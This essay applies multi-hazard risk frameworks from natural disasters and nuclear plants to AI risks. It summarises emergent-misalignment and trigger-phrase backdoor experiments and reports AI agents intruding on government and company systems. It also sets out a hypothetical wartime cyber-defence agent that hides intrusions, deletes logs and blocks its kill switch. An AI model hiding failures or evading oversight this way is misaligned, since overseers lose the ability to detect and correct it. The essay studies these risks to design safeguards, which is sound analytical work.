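In *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks, with an application to Guatemala*, Gill, Malamud and colleagues (2020) adapted the worldwide grid to one country. They went through each cell using published literature, 267 bulletins from the civil protection agency, field visits, 19 interviews and a workshop. No single type of evidence supported every interaction they included. The international literature supported 32, the interviews 28 and the bulletins nine.

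The team found 50 possible interactions among 19 types of hazard for the whole country, and 114 in a second grid for the southern highlands alone. The second grid had more, even though it covered a smaller area, because it divided the hazards into 33 subtypes. "Landslide", for instance, became rockfalls, debris flows, volcanic mudflows and so on. In both grids the team filled about a tenth of the cells. The number of interactions in a grid is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how finely its makers divided the hazards.

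The workshop showed how much the result also depends on who is asked. Sixteen staff of Guatemala's civil protection agency each drew the triggering links they thought relevant to the country. One drew eight, another drew 35, and the median was 15. Together they proposed 86 different links. *Regional Interaction Frameworks to Support Multi-Hazard Approaches to Disaster Risk Reduction*, a supplement by Gill, Malamud and colleagues with the detailed results, reports that all 16 people agreed on only two links, from earthquakes to landslides and from storms to floods. Sixty-seven of the 86 links were each proposed by four people or fewer.

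The team compared these links with its own national grid. The workshop participants had identified 25 of the grid's 50 interactions. They may have missed some of the others because they drew only triggering links, while five of the 50 interactions involved only increased probability. The participants also proposed 61 links that were not in the grid. When the team counted only links drawn by at least three people, these extra links fell to 10, while the matches fell from 25 to 22.

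Requiring a few votes therefore removed most of the disagreement with little loss, but it could not add links that nobody had thought of. The comparison also assumes the researchers' grid is correct, and some participants may have known better. When Gill returned in 2018 with a draft, some people questioned particular entries, such as landslides causing tsunamis, and changed their minds after discussing the evidence. Only five of the 21 people interviewed had access to scientific journals or regularly used them.

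These were specialists judging familiar hazards in their own country. People judging AI risks have far fewer cases to learn from, so their grids could easily differ more. A sensible procedure would be to have several people fill in the grid separately, show them the evidence, let them revise, and publish the disagreements that remain.

### A grid for misalignment, misuse and war

An AI grid can start with four hazards: misalignment, misuse by non-state groups, regional war and great-power war. Regional war here means any armed conflict except a war between great powers, following *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). The paper's category includes civil wars, proxy wars, wars between a great power and a smaller state, and fighting by non-state groups. To avoid overlap with that last group, misuse here means attacks that a non-state group makes outside a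 regional war.

The table has a row for each of the 12 ordered pairs. "Observed case" means the first hazard has led to the second, and "experiment" means researchers have produced the effect under controlled conditions. "Argument only" means there is a reasoned mechanism but no case or experiment. "None found" means there is not even a developed argument. Each grade applies to the whole link, so good evidence for half of it is not enough.

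| Link | How the first hazard could affect the second | Relation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment to misuse | An AI system leaks attack tools or leaves a way into a network, and criminals use it | Increased probability | None found |
| Misalignment to regional war | A government blames a neighbour for an AI agent's intrusion, or an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target | Triggering | Argument only |
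| Misalignment to great-power war | The same mistakes happen between great powers | Triggering | Argument only |
| Misuse to misalignment | A group retrains a model for one harmful task, and the model becomes harmful in other ways | Triggering | Experiment |
| Misuse to regional war | A state retaliates for an AI-assisted attack against the country it believes sheltered the attackers | Triggering | Argument only |
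| Misuse to great-power war | Forged messages or recordings mislead leaders during a crisis | Increased probability | Argument only |
| Regional war to misalignment | Armies and governments deploy AI in a hurry, give it wider powers and find its failures harder to detect | Increased probability and amplification | Argument only |
| Regional war to misuse | Fighters pass on skills and technology to groups elsewhere | Increased probability | Argument only |
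| Regional war to great-power war | Great powers back opposite sides and begin to fight each other | Triggering | Observed case, without AI |
| Great-power war to misalignment | The same pressures act on countries with more advanced AI | Increased probability and amplification | Argument only |
| Great-power war to misuse | Weapons skills spread, and police and intelligence services are busy with the war | Increased probability and amplification | Argument only |
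| Great-power war to regional war | A great power's defeat or withdrawal leaves territory for others to fight over | Triggering | Observed case, without AI |

Both observed cases are wars that led to other wars. Austria-Hungary's war with Serbia grew into the First World War, and Japan's defeat in 1945 led to wars of independence in Indonesia and Indochina. Of the links that involve AI, only the one from misuse to misalignment has experimental support, and the rest depend on argument.

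The grades also depend on how one defines the rows. Terrorist attacks have started wars before, as the attacks of September 2001 did in Afghanistan. The link from misuse to regional war would count as observed if the row covered all terrorism, but it covers only attacks that use AI, so these earlier cases are analogies. They make the link more credible but do not show how much difference AI would make.

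The line marked "none found" stays in the table because the mechanism is possible, and an empty cell could mean either that an analyst had ruled the link out or that nobody had looked. Gill and Malamud kept their 16 conceivable interactions for the same reason.

### When misuse makes a model misaligned

The evidence for this link comes from *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished AI model further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

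The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how the model behaves in general, since the researchers had picked the eight questions.

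The misaligned answers did not appear when the team trained a model on secure code instead. They were also nearly absent when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. So the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. It also seems to matter that the assistant in the examples was harming a user who had not asked for flawed code.

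The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That version gave misaligned answers mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could have judged the model safe.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports in place of code. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that they could largely reverse the effect by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. In Gill and Malamud's terms, this further training impedes the link.

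The experiments support a causal link because the models differed only in their fine-tuning. A criminal group that retrained a model to write malicious software might therefore also make it harmful in ways the group did not intend. But researchers did the fine-tuning in these experiments, and they mostly measured what the models said in short conversations. A model that says AI should rule humanity may not act on this over days of independent work. The models are also older and weaker than the leading ones of 2026. "Experiment" is therefore the right grade for this link, and raising the grade would take a documented case of a group losing control of a model it had retrained.

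### When war puts misaligned systems to use

Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways that smaller wars could increase the harm from AI systems that escape human control. They call this hypothesis their most speculative.

The first mechanism is deployment pressure. A government at war is short of time and money, and may put an AI system into use before testing it properly. This would make it more likely that a misaligned system is among those deployed. The increase would be smaller if safe systems were nearly as fast and capable as unsafe ones, because an army would then gain little by skipping safety work. Armies also have reasons to prefer weapons that behave predictably.

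War may also amplify the hazard of misaligned AI by giving AI systems wider powers. A state that has lost many of its officials and officers in a long conflict may use AI to replace them in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system in those roles would have more information and authority to pursue its own ends. Kempkey and colleagues accept that the effect could be small, or even go the other way, if AI helps officials rather than replacing them and people can still intervene.

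Finally, failures may be harder to detect and stop. Leaders who think early use of AI will win the war may commit to a system before they understand it. Many different AI systems and people would also be interacting, which makes it harder to notice a failure, trace it to its source and intervene. But wars attract intense surveillance, and AI-based monitoring could make some failures easier to see.

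Each of these mechanisms involves an AI system that is already misaligned, or could be. War raises the chance that someone deploys it or worsens the harm that follows, but doesn't make a well-behaved system misaligned. The table therefore lists the relation as increased probability and amplification, not triggering. For the same reason, better training would help before a war, but once one had started, the useful safeguards would be limits on what AI systems may do and people with the time to watch them.

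All three mechanisms assume that the countries and groups fighting smaller wars can get dangerously powerful AI systems. Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when this will happen. The assumption is easier to accept for great-power war, because the great powers have more advanced systems. But Kempkey and colleagues do not examine misalignment in a great-power war, so that row of the table extends their reasoning.

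### When a misaligned system could start a war

A misaligned AI system could help start a war if a government mistook its actions for an attack by another state. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, intruded on Australian and US government sites. The Associated Press described the US incidents more mildly, reporting in September that agents had "probed" the sites. Under either description, agents reached government systems without permission, which is the first step in this mechanism.

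The later steps would be harder to complete, because the intrusion would have to look like the work of a hostile state and the victim would have to respond before learning the truth. Australia and the United States are allies and the agents belonged to an American company, so a dangerous misunderstanding was unlikely. It would be more likely if an agent from one country entered a rival's military network during a crisis.

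Delay would make such a mistake more likely, and companies do not always recognise their own agents at once. OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A government that expected an attack within hours might not wait that long. Even a prompt admission might not help, since a rival government could suspect that "our AI did it" was an excuse.

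The Cold War record is somewhat reassuring. According to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and none led to war because people had time to check them. Kempkey and colleagues worry that AI will shorten the time available for decisions and fill a crisis with false information. They also describe a more direct route to war, in which an autonomous weapon in a proxy war misidentifies its target and fires on a great power's forces. Both arguments are reasonable, but the intrusions of 2026 are not examples of either. Those intrusions showed that AI agents can get into government systems, but not whether a government would go to war over it.

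### Why the table contains no numbers

It would be easy to give each link a strength between 0 and 1, and the result would look more like engineering. But the evidence does not support such figures, as the best-documented link, from regional war to great-power war, shows. Kempkey and colleagues describe direct escalation with this formula:

rate of regional wars × chance that great powers take opposite sides × chance that this creates pressure to escalate × chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail

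They write the result as the probability of a great-power war given a regional war. Strictly, the product is the rate at which great-power wars start in this way. Leaving out the first factor gives the probability for one regional war. Either way, the difficulty is finding values for the other factors.

During the Cold War there were dozens of proxy conflicts, and none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This could mean that there was little pressure to escalate, or that the pressure was high and diplomacy contained it each time. We can't tell which from the record alone. Kempkey and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing the false alarms and a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. In about two-fifths of those cases, the adversary escalated anyway. If diplomacy prevented war and AI makes diplomacy harder, we can't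 rely on the Cold War record to predict the future.

The factors may not be independent either. States often use proxies so they can deny involvement, and they may take more care to keep it deniable when they are more deeply involved. A higher value for the second factor could then mean a lower value for the third.

The evidence for misalignment is weaker still, and Kempkey and colleagues decline to put numbers on it to avoid "false precision". When they call an effect "likely", they mean that they are fairly confident of its direction, not that it is large. The 20% from the fine-tuning experiments is the share of misaligned answers to eight questions after one kind of training. It is not the probability that a group misusing AI will end up with a misaligned system, which would also depend on how many groups fine-tune models, what data they use, and what they then let the models do.

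There is also some data on the link from regional war to misuse. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and people linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Most of the growth came before the reports of infiltration, which weakens the case that the war spread skills to criminals. Kempkey and colleagues also point out that these were human skills, not knowledge of AI. A coefficient based on these attacks would therefore not measure the link in the table.

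If the matrix used numbers, people would also be tempted to multiply them along a chain, such as from misuse to misalignment, then to regional war and on to great-power war. "Misalignment" in the first link could be a small model that gives vicious answers in conversation, while the second link requires an agent capable of breaking into a government network. As with the small landslide that cannot block a river, the two links may not fit together, and multiplying their strengths would hide this.

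### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is better treated as a shared driver than as a fifth hazard in the grid. It can rush poorly tested AI systems into service, but it is not an event with a beginning from which later effects can be traced.

Treating a shared driver separately also keeps analysts from mistaking correlation for causation. If rivalry between two states raised the risk of both war and misalignment, the two would tend to appear in the same years, even if neither affected the other. An analyst who concluded that war causes misalignment would expect a ceasefire to make AI safer, but it would not, because the rivalry would continue. By contrast, the deployment pressure that Kempkey and colleagues describe comes from the urgency of the war and should ease when the fighting stops. In practice, the effects of rivalry and deployment pressure would be hard to separate, because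 rival states at war have both.

Gill and Malamud's 2016 framework includes slow background processes, such as urbanisation, but keeps them in a separate group from natural hazards and lets them act on the links between hazards as well as on the hazards themselves. Competitive pressure could be listed beside the AI grid in the same way, with a note of the hazards it makes more likely and the links it strengthens. For instance, it could strengthen the link from war to misalignment if companies competing for military contracts were less willing to tell a government that a system was not ready.

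Kempkey and colleagues identify five variables that recur in their analysis: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, how threatened the great powers feel, the spread of AI capabilities, and the weakening of international norms. They suggest prioritizing these because improving one could reduce several risks at once. For example, if governments had a faster and more trusted way to ask AI companies about an intrusion, they would have better information in a crisis, whether the intruder was a misaligned agent or a criminal.

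The same overlap makes the risks hard to add up. If the spread of AI contributes to three pathways, an analyst who estimates each separately and adds the results may count its contribution three times. If the pathways reinforce one another, the total may be too low. Kempkey and colleagues mention both problems but do not try to work out which is larger.

### Three hazards at once, and loops

A matrix of hazard pairs can't represent an effect that needs two causes. Gill's example is a drought and a lightning strike that together start a wildfire. The matrix can show that drought makes wildfires more likely and that lightning triggers them, but not that the lightning might not have started one if the ground had been wet.

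The Pacaya volcano erupted on 27 May 2010 and covered much of Guatemala City with ash. Tropical Storm Agatha arrived two days later. The ash had blocked the drains, so the flooding was worse than the storm alone would have caused. The eruption did not cause the storm, and the ash would not have flooded the city without the storm. Gill and Malamud's addition of catalysis lets an analyst record that the eruption strengthened the link from storm to flood. But the analyst has to think of the combination first, and going through the pairs one at a time does not reveal it.

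A compound AI failure could easily depend on three hazards together. Suppose that a criminal group fine-tunes a model and the model becomes misaligned, while a war has drawn away the people who would normally notice. In peacetime, they might have shut the model down within hours, and without the criminals' fine-tuning, it would not have become misaligned. The matrix has an entry for misuse leading to misalignment and another for war making misalignment worse, but none for the two effects combined.

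Listing all such combinations for natural hazards would take a great deal of work. The 21 hazards form 210 pairs, and asking what each pair could jointly do to each hazard would mean examining 4,410 cells. The AI grid has only four hazards, which form six pairs. Each pair could act on either of the two remaining hazards, which adds just 12 cells. An analyst could go through them in an afternoon, although there would be even less evidence for them than for the first 12.

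Hazards can also form loops. A landslide can block a river and cause a flood, and the rising water can wear away the blockage and set off more landslides. A reader can trace a loop on the grid by following the filled cells back to the starting hazard. But the grid doesn't include time or size, so the reader can't tell from it whether a loop dies out after one round or grows.

The AI grid contains a loop of this kind. A regional war leads a government to deploy an AI agent in a hurry, and the agent breaks into another country's network. That country takes this for an attack and joins the war, and both sides then deploy more agents with less testing. Whether the loop would escalate depends largely on whether the truth about the first intrusion came out before the second country retaliated. To judge that, an analyst needs to know who would investigate, how long it would take and what each government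 would do in the meantime, which is more information than a matrix cell can hold.

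## Turning a pair of hazards into accident scenarios

A filled cell in a hazard matrix records only that one hazard can affect another. To show what would break first, who would notice, and what they could still do about it, analysts write a *scenario*, an ordered account of one way the resulting accident could happen.

In January 2026, engineers at Japan's Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the construction company Kajima published a procedure for writing such scenarios. *Development of a Risk Assessment Method Under the Multi-Hazard of Earthquake* covers an earthquake that shakes a nuclear plant and causes a tsunami that floods it. The procedure is for plants whose operators have already assessed each hazard separately, so it addresses only what changes when both occur.

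### From a timeline to a diagram

The analysts first agree on a general time sequence, so that specialists in earthquakes, floods and reactors all have the same accident in mind. Higo, Miura and colleagues had already drawn up an example at the same institute in *Identification of Unique Events Induced by a Combination of Seismic and Tsunami* (2022). In their sequence, the earthquake damages equipment, and it may also shift the ground or start a reactor accident. Staff then have to cool the reactor and prepare for the tsunami at the same time, and the wave arrives before they have finished.

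Next, the analysts look for events that happen only, or happen differently, when the two hazards combine. At Fukushima Daiichi, for example, two operators were checking the plant's systems because of the earthquake when the tsunami killed them.

The 2026 paper lists 20 general combination events for an imaginary Japanese plant to help with the search. For each event, the analysts study piping diagrams, layout drawings and existing assessments, and visit the plant, to find the equipment and tasks it could involve. They discard whatever does not matter, a step called *screening*, and decide which of the remaining events need a probability.

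Finally, they work out which events depend on one another or share a cause, put them in time order and draw an *event-flow diagram*, a branching chart of questions. Did the earthquake change the shape of the ground? Did it damage the seawall, or the seals and barriers that keep water out, or both? Did it start a reactor accident? Did the staff finish their preparations before the wave came? Each route through the chart is a scenario. Some scenarios need only an ordinary assessment of one hazard, because nothing in them depends on the combination. Water could enter a damaged plant in many ways, so analysts group similar routes and study one from each group.

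Both papers leave out aftershocks and every wave but the largest. This keeps the diagrams manageable, but the same simplification would have missed the aftershocks and later tsunami warnings that delayed repairs at Fukushima.

### Twenty events that need both hazards

Higo and colleagues sort their events into changes in the tsunami, failures of equipment, and disruption of the staff's work. Dividing the 2026 list more finely, into five groups based on what the earthquake changes, separates problems that need different remedies. A few events could go in more than one group.

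Four of the 20 events change the path of the water. The earthquake may break breakwaters or river levees outside the plant, so that the wave arrives by a different route. It may also lower the whole site, as happened at Onagawa, so that a wave that would have stopped at the edge can run across it.

Six events weaken the protection against the tsunami. For example, a rock slope may collapse onto the seawall, or the shaking may damage the hinges and seals of watertight doors and let water into a building that would otherwise have stayed dry.

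In another four, the earthquake changes the condition of equipment. An outdoor pump may survive the shaking but be too weak to withstand a wave it could have withstood before the earthquake. A tank may come loose from its supports, float away when the water arrives and ram other equipment.

Four events concern access and work. Debris or work on the reactor may keep staff from reaching the sluice gates they should close before the wave arrives. People leaving a building after an earthquake may also use an unusual exit, which then lets the water in.

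The last two events concern the people, equipment and time available. The tsunami may interrupt the response to an accident that the earthquake started, and it may wreck the machinery responders are using. Or the plant may have enough staff and pumps for either emergency but not both.

The list is meant as a prompt. Higo and colleagues had 21 events, including a separate entry, missing from the 2026 list, for damage to buildings and the equipment in their outer walls. As with the hazard grids for Guatemala, the total depends partly on how finely the makers divided the categories. The 2026 paper therefore tells analysts to check the list against each plant for omissions and entries that do not apply.

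### Deciding what to leave out

No team can follow every combination event to every pump and valve. The 2026 procedure lets analysts drop an item if any one of four conditions holds:

- it lies outside the scope of the assessment
- closer study shows that it plays no part in a combination event
- it stands where the hazards demonstrably cannot affect it
- something else involved in the same event is much weaker.

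Analysts may then leave out anything whose failure would make little difference. They may also leave out anything strong enough to withstand the hazard levels under study, and assume it keeps working.

These rules are sensible, but they rely on earlier judgements that may be wrong. At Fukushima, an analyst who trusted TEPCO's estimate of a 6.1-metre tsunami could have concluded that the sea would never reach the basement switchgear and dropped it from the analysis. Siu and colleagues report that risk analysts generally discounted external floods before 2011, and they warn against dismissing events at plants of a different design or in another country. They recommend an approach from earthquake studies, in which the estimate represents the range of views among informed specialists and not just the best guess of a few. Giving even a small weight to the 15-metre trial calculation might have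 kept the switchgear in the analysis.

The rule about weaker items can also go out of date. If a tank is much weaker than the pump beside it, analysts can leave the pump out of the analysis and concentrate on the tank. Once engineers have reinforced the tank, the pump may be the weakest part.

Another error is what Siu and colleagues call "game over" modelling, such as assuming that any flood above a certain height will melt the core. The same tsunami that hit its neighbours also hit Unit 6 at Fukushima Daiichi, and its core did not melt. The assumption distorts decisions, even though it looks cautious, because it makes a higher seawall seem more valuable than it is compared with better warnings, watertight buildings, flood-resistant equipment or the ability to restore power afterwards.

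The 2026 procedure could allow this error because it gives low priority to detailed scenarios in which the shaking and the wave are each severe enough to make core damage almost certain. This saves effort, but if the earlier tsunami assessment assumed that floods above a certain height always cause core damage, the combined assessment will repeat the mistake.

Analysts who focus on extreme floods can also miss the danger from moderate ones. Siu and colleagues quote a description of this kind of danger as an "uncommon combination of non-uncommon events". After Fukushima, inspectors of flood defences at US plants found that floods well below the design level could cause significant risk if a seal around a pipe failed or water entered by a route that nobody had analysed. A flood can cause problems without submerging anything. At Cruas in France in 2009, vegetation in the floodwater cut off a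 reactor's service water.

### Blayais, 1999

Hazards can combine without striking at the same time. On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm with winds of 180 to 200 kilometres per hour reached the Blayais nuclear plant, on the Gironde estuary in south-western France. The storm cut power lines and drove waves over the dyke. Three of the plant's four reactors were at full power.

France's nuclear safety institute (IPSN) published the first detailed account, *Rapport sur l'inondation du site du Blayais*. According to the report, all four units lost their auxiliary grid supply at about 19:30, and Units 2 and 4 lost their main supply as well. Diesel generators powered those two units until the main supply returned at about 22:20.

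Accounts differ on when the flood began. IPSN, relying on the operator, Électricité de France (EDF), also put it at about 19:30. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) puts the first water over the dyke at about 21:30. The later time fits the usual description of Blayais as a power failure followed by a flood, but the disagreement makes that order less certain. In both accounts, the flood began while two units were still running on diesels.

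The power failure affected how the staff handled the flood. At 22:00 a high-water alarm for the estuary reached Unit 4. The operators apparently thought the power-failure procedure they were already following covered it, and they did not pass the alarm on to the other units, although their instructions required it. IPSN concluded that if they had, Unit 1 would have been shut down earlier, and its decay heat would then have started falling sooner. Floodwater and fallen trees also kept anyone from reaching the site until about 02:00.

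The tide that evening was ordinary, with a coefficient of 77 on the French tidal scale, while the plant's designers had allowed for the maximum of 120. The nearest gauge recorded a high of 4.46 metres before it failed, below the top of the 5.2-metre dyke. But the wind raised waves of 1.5 to 2 metres on the estuary, and the designers had not considered such waves on top of high water. EDF already knew that the dyke was too low even without the waves, and had moved the date for raising it from 2000 to 2002.

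Water ran through gaps in the covers of service trenches, filled underground galleries, burst a fire door and spread into the basements of Units 1 and 2. Both units lost the pumps meant to protect the reactor if its cooling circuit broke, and Unit 1 lost one of its two sets of essential cooling-water pumps. The other set and the emergency water supply to the steam generators kept working. IPSN estimated that if that supply had failed the next morning, the staff of Unit 1 would have had more than ten hours before the core melted. EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations* gives the flood's rating as level 2 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events.

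*Development of a Probabilistic Risk Assessment Method for Combined Hazards* (Choi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hazards whose forces overlap from hazards that arrive in sequence, with the second striking before anyone has repaired the damage from the first. Blayais could have become an example of the second kind, because the plant was still vulnerable after the water had gone. Staff did not get a safety injection pump working again in each unit until 4 January, and a period of high tides was due to begin on 21 January. IPSN wanted the dyke repaired and the water's routes into the buildings closed before then.

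The distinction matters for screening by frequency. Choi and colleagues calculated that a 60-second earthquake and a ten-minute tornado would coincide at an imaginary site less than once in ten billion years, far below their screening level of once in 100,000 years. But if the earthquake left damage that took 90 days to repair, the period in which a tornado could make things worse would be nearly 12,000 times as long, and the frequency could be as high as about once in a million years. This pair would still fall below the screening level, but a pair of more common hazards might not. Choi and colleagues add that analysts should not ignore even a very rare combination if it could have severe consequences.

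After Blayais, French engineers screened flood hazards more carefully. They listed every phenomenon that might flood a nuclear site, regardless of how often it occurred in France. Then they removed those that geography ruled out at the French sites and those that another entry covered. Thirteen remained, eight more than the existing safety rule had identified, and the additions included wind-driven waves.

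### A cyber-defence agent in wartime

The five groups also suggest questions about AI. In a hypothetical case, a state enters a regional war and deploys an AI agent to defend a military network. The agent can change firewall settings, isolate computers and install software updates. Its operators want a secure network, but during training the agent came to pursue a low number of *recorded* intrusions, and it will hide an intrusion if that is easier than stopping it.

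The misalignment is imaginary, but armies are working on agents with similar jobs. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* describes a US Army project for agents that respond to attacks by adjusting firewalls and fixing vulnerabilities. The Army wants an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function. Ukraine, which is at war, has begun work on integrating AI agents into its military command systems, a different use from cyber defense, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *ЗСУ інтегрують АІ-агентів в системи управління* (2026).

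In this case, the war takes the place of the earthquake, and the table asks what it changes.

| What the war changes | Question for the analyst | Possible answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The path of the harm | What can the agent reach now that it could not reach in peacetime? | Commanders have connected it to the networks of allies and suppliers |
| The protection against it | Which checks have people relaxed? | The agent no longer needs approval to isolate computers |
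| The condition of equipment | What still works, but with less margin? | Backup servers are doing everyday work because an attack destroyed the main ones |
| Access and work | Could staff still carry out the planned response? | The kill switch works only through a network that the agent can block |
| People, equipment and time | Who would respond, and what else would they be doing? | The people who review the agent's records are fighting off enemy hackers |

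Different answers lead to different scenarios. In one, enemy hackers enter the network and the agent deletes the record of their entry. Reviewers would have compared the agent's records with other data in peacetime, but they have all moved to more urgent work. The hackers stay for weeks, then shut down the army's supply system on the day of an offensive.

In another scenario, the agent keeps intrusions down by cutting off every connection that attacks often come from, including those that suppliers use, so deliveries fail. The staff assume the enemy is responsible and follow their cyberattack procedure, which gives the agent wider powers. It cuts off more connections, and the army has no spare servers to work around it. The staff's mistake resembles the one at Blayais, where operators treated a new problem as part of the one they were already handling.

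The third scenario begins like the first, with hackers in the network and an agent that hides them. But a separate recorder, which the agent cannot alter, copies the traffic to a small team with no other duties. Within an hour the team sees that the agent's records leave out an intrusion. They revoke the agent's access through their own connection, and people take over the defence. The hackers have copied some files and the network is slow for several days, but supplies keep moving.

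All three scenarios fit on one event-flow diagram. It would branch on whether anyone had a record that the agent could not change, whether the staff recognised the agent as the cause, and whether they could cut the agent off without losing the network.

Screening this diagram could lead to the same errors as at a nuclear plant. An analyst might reason that the army doesn't allow agents to act without approval, and so drop every scenario in which one does. That premise would be true of the US Army today. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a human checks all of its agents' work, but that the command would give the agents more autonomy as they proved themselves. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*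 adds that the Army has yet to decide which actions agents may take in response to an attack. A decision to drop these scenarios should therefore expire whenever the permissions change.

Dropping every scenario in which the agent leaves its own network would be equally wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australian government computers had not been instructed to attack anything, as Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) notes.

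The "game over" error would be to assume that a misaligned agent on a military network always means disaster. People who assumed this would spend all their money on preventing misalignment and none on the separate recorder that changed the outcome in the third scenario. In these scenarios, a slightly wrong aim, an overworked team and a shortage of servers are together enough to cause an accident, even if the agent has no extraordinary abilities.

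### Whether the procedure works for AI

Scenario writing does best on the decision part of the transfer test. An army could install a separate recorder, give staff their own way to cut off the agent, and keep a few reviewers free of other duties, all without knowing how likely each scenario is. Managers at the Izmit refinery used their two fire scenarios in much the same way.

The inputs are harder to obtain. The 2026 procedure starts from a finished assessment of each hazard on its own, and no comparable assessment exists for a misaligned agent in military use. The five questions can replace the list of 20 events, but they come from the study of earthquakes and tsunamis, so they may miss problems with no physical counterpart, such as an agent that behaves well only during testing.

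The assumption about timing fails because an earthquake always comes before the tsunami it causes, whereas the agent's aims may diverge from its operators' before the war, during it or not at all. An analyst of AI failures would therefore need several time sequences, some of which begin in training, long before the war.

People also play a larger part in the cyber-defence case, where nearly every branch depends on what someone notices, believes or decides. The 2026 paper leaves out the analysis of human error but says that specialists in it must take part in any study of a real plant. The cyber-defence analysis would need those specialists from the start.

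Screening transfers least well to AI because nobody can yet say how much wartime pressure an AI system or its overseers could take before failing, whereas an engineer can test how much force a tank withstands. Analysts can still drop scenarios that are out of scope or would do little harm, provided they write down the reason, but they have no good basis for judging that safeguards are strong enough to justify dropping one. The procedure is still useful for writing AI scenarios, with looser timing and more attention to people.

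### What could replace a plant inspection

Visiting a plant lets analysts check whether the drawings match what was built. Under the 2026 procedure, equipment makers, builders and specialists in earthquakes and tsunamis walk through the plant together, because each is likely to notice different problems. At Blayais, such a team might have noticed that the trench covers were not watertight.

Inspections can also reveal whether staff follow written procedures. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, reported around 2011 that the Gravelines plant had not applied its special operating rules for floods since 2008 or implemented their 2010 replacement. At Blayais, more than ten years after the missed alarm, inspectors found that the criteria for flood alerts were inconsistent. At Fessenheim, ASN found that the people concerned did not know well enough how weather data was supposed to reach the operators.

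AI analysts have no comparable way to look for hidden faults. They can read a list of an agent's permissions, but they can't inspect a model's aims as reliably as an engineer can inspect a wall for holes. Incident reports could fill part of the gap by showing which routes agents have taken, which safeguards stopped them, and how long people took to notice. But they cover only incidents that someone discovered and disclosed, so the hidden intrusion in the first scenario would not appear in them until the damage was done.

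Deployment records could show weaknesses before an accident. Useful records would include every change to an agent's permissions, the number of reviewers on duty, the result of each kill switch test and the time people took to approve each action. If one reviewer approved hundreds of actions an hour, the human check would exist mainly on paper, like the flood rules at Gravelines. The audit trail that the US Army wants could supply much of this information, as long as the agent cannot edit it.

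Outside analysts may never see such records. US Cyber Command has set up a task force to speed the deployment of commercial AI models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A military could instead use its own inspectors, preferably ones who do not report to the commander in charge of the agent. During an exercise, the inspectors could trigger the kill switch without warning, time the staff's response and see whether the network still worked without the agent.

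## Calculating the risk of hazards that strike together

A scenario describes how an accident could happen, but a manager choosing between a higher seawall and a stronger pump house also needs to know how often each kind of accident is likely to happen and how much harm it would do. *Quantitative risk analysis* estimates risk by multiplying the frequency of a hazard by the probability of damage and the harm that follows. Natech analysts usually do this for one natural hazard at a time and add up the results. That gives roughly the right frequency of damage unless one hazard weakens the plant against the next.

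### The calculation for one natural hazard

*Industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards* (Krausmann, Cozzani and colleagues, 2011) describes a nine-step procedure for chemical plants. The procedure starts with how often the hazard occurs and how strong it is at the site. An earthquake shakes some places harder than others, so analysts describe it by the *peak ground acceleration* at the plant, often as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. For floods they use the depth and speed of the water, and for lightning the number of strikes per square kilometre per year. They can simplify the work by choosing a few *reference events*, such as the flood expected at the site once in 200 years.

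The analysts then list the equipment that could release something dangerous and decide how it might break. Krausmann and colleagues distinguish a leak through a 10-millimetre hole, the loss of a tank's whole contents over more than ten minutes, and the same loss in under two minutes. For each release, an *event tree* branches on whether the safeguards work and whether the material catches fire, and each branch ends in an outcome such as a pool of burning liquid or a drifting toxic cloud.

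Fragility is the chance that a given hazard will break a given piece of equipment. If a flood comes once in 200 years and has a 30% chance of breaking a particular tank, it will break that tank at a rate of 0.005 × 0.3, or 0.0015 a year. The 30% is hard to estimate. Detailed structural models work for a single tank but take too much work for a whole refinery, so analysts use simpler damage models based partly on past accidents. In 2011 Krausmann and colleagues thought these simpler models needed more development and validation.

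A conventional analysis can usually consider one broken tank at a time, but an earthquake can break several at once, as one did at the Izmit refinery, so analysts have to consider combinations. Suppose an earthquake has a 30% chance of breaking one tank and a 20% chance of breaking another. If the tanks fail independently at that level of shaking, both break in 6% of such earthquakes, only the first in 24%, only the second in 14%, and neither in 56%. Two tanks with the same badly designed anchor bolts would not fail independently. Four tanks can fail in 15 combinations and 20 tanks in more than a million, so analysts keep only the credible ones.

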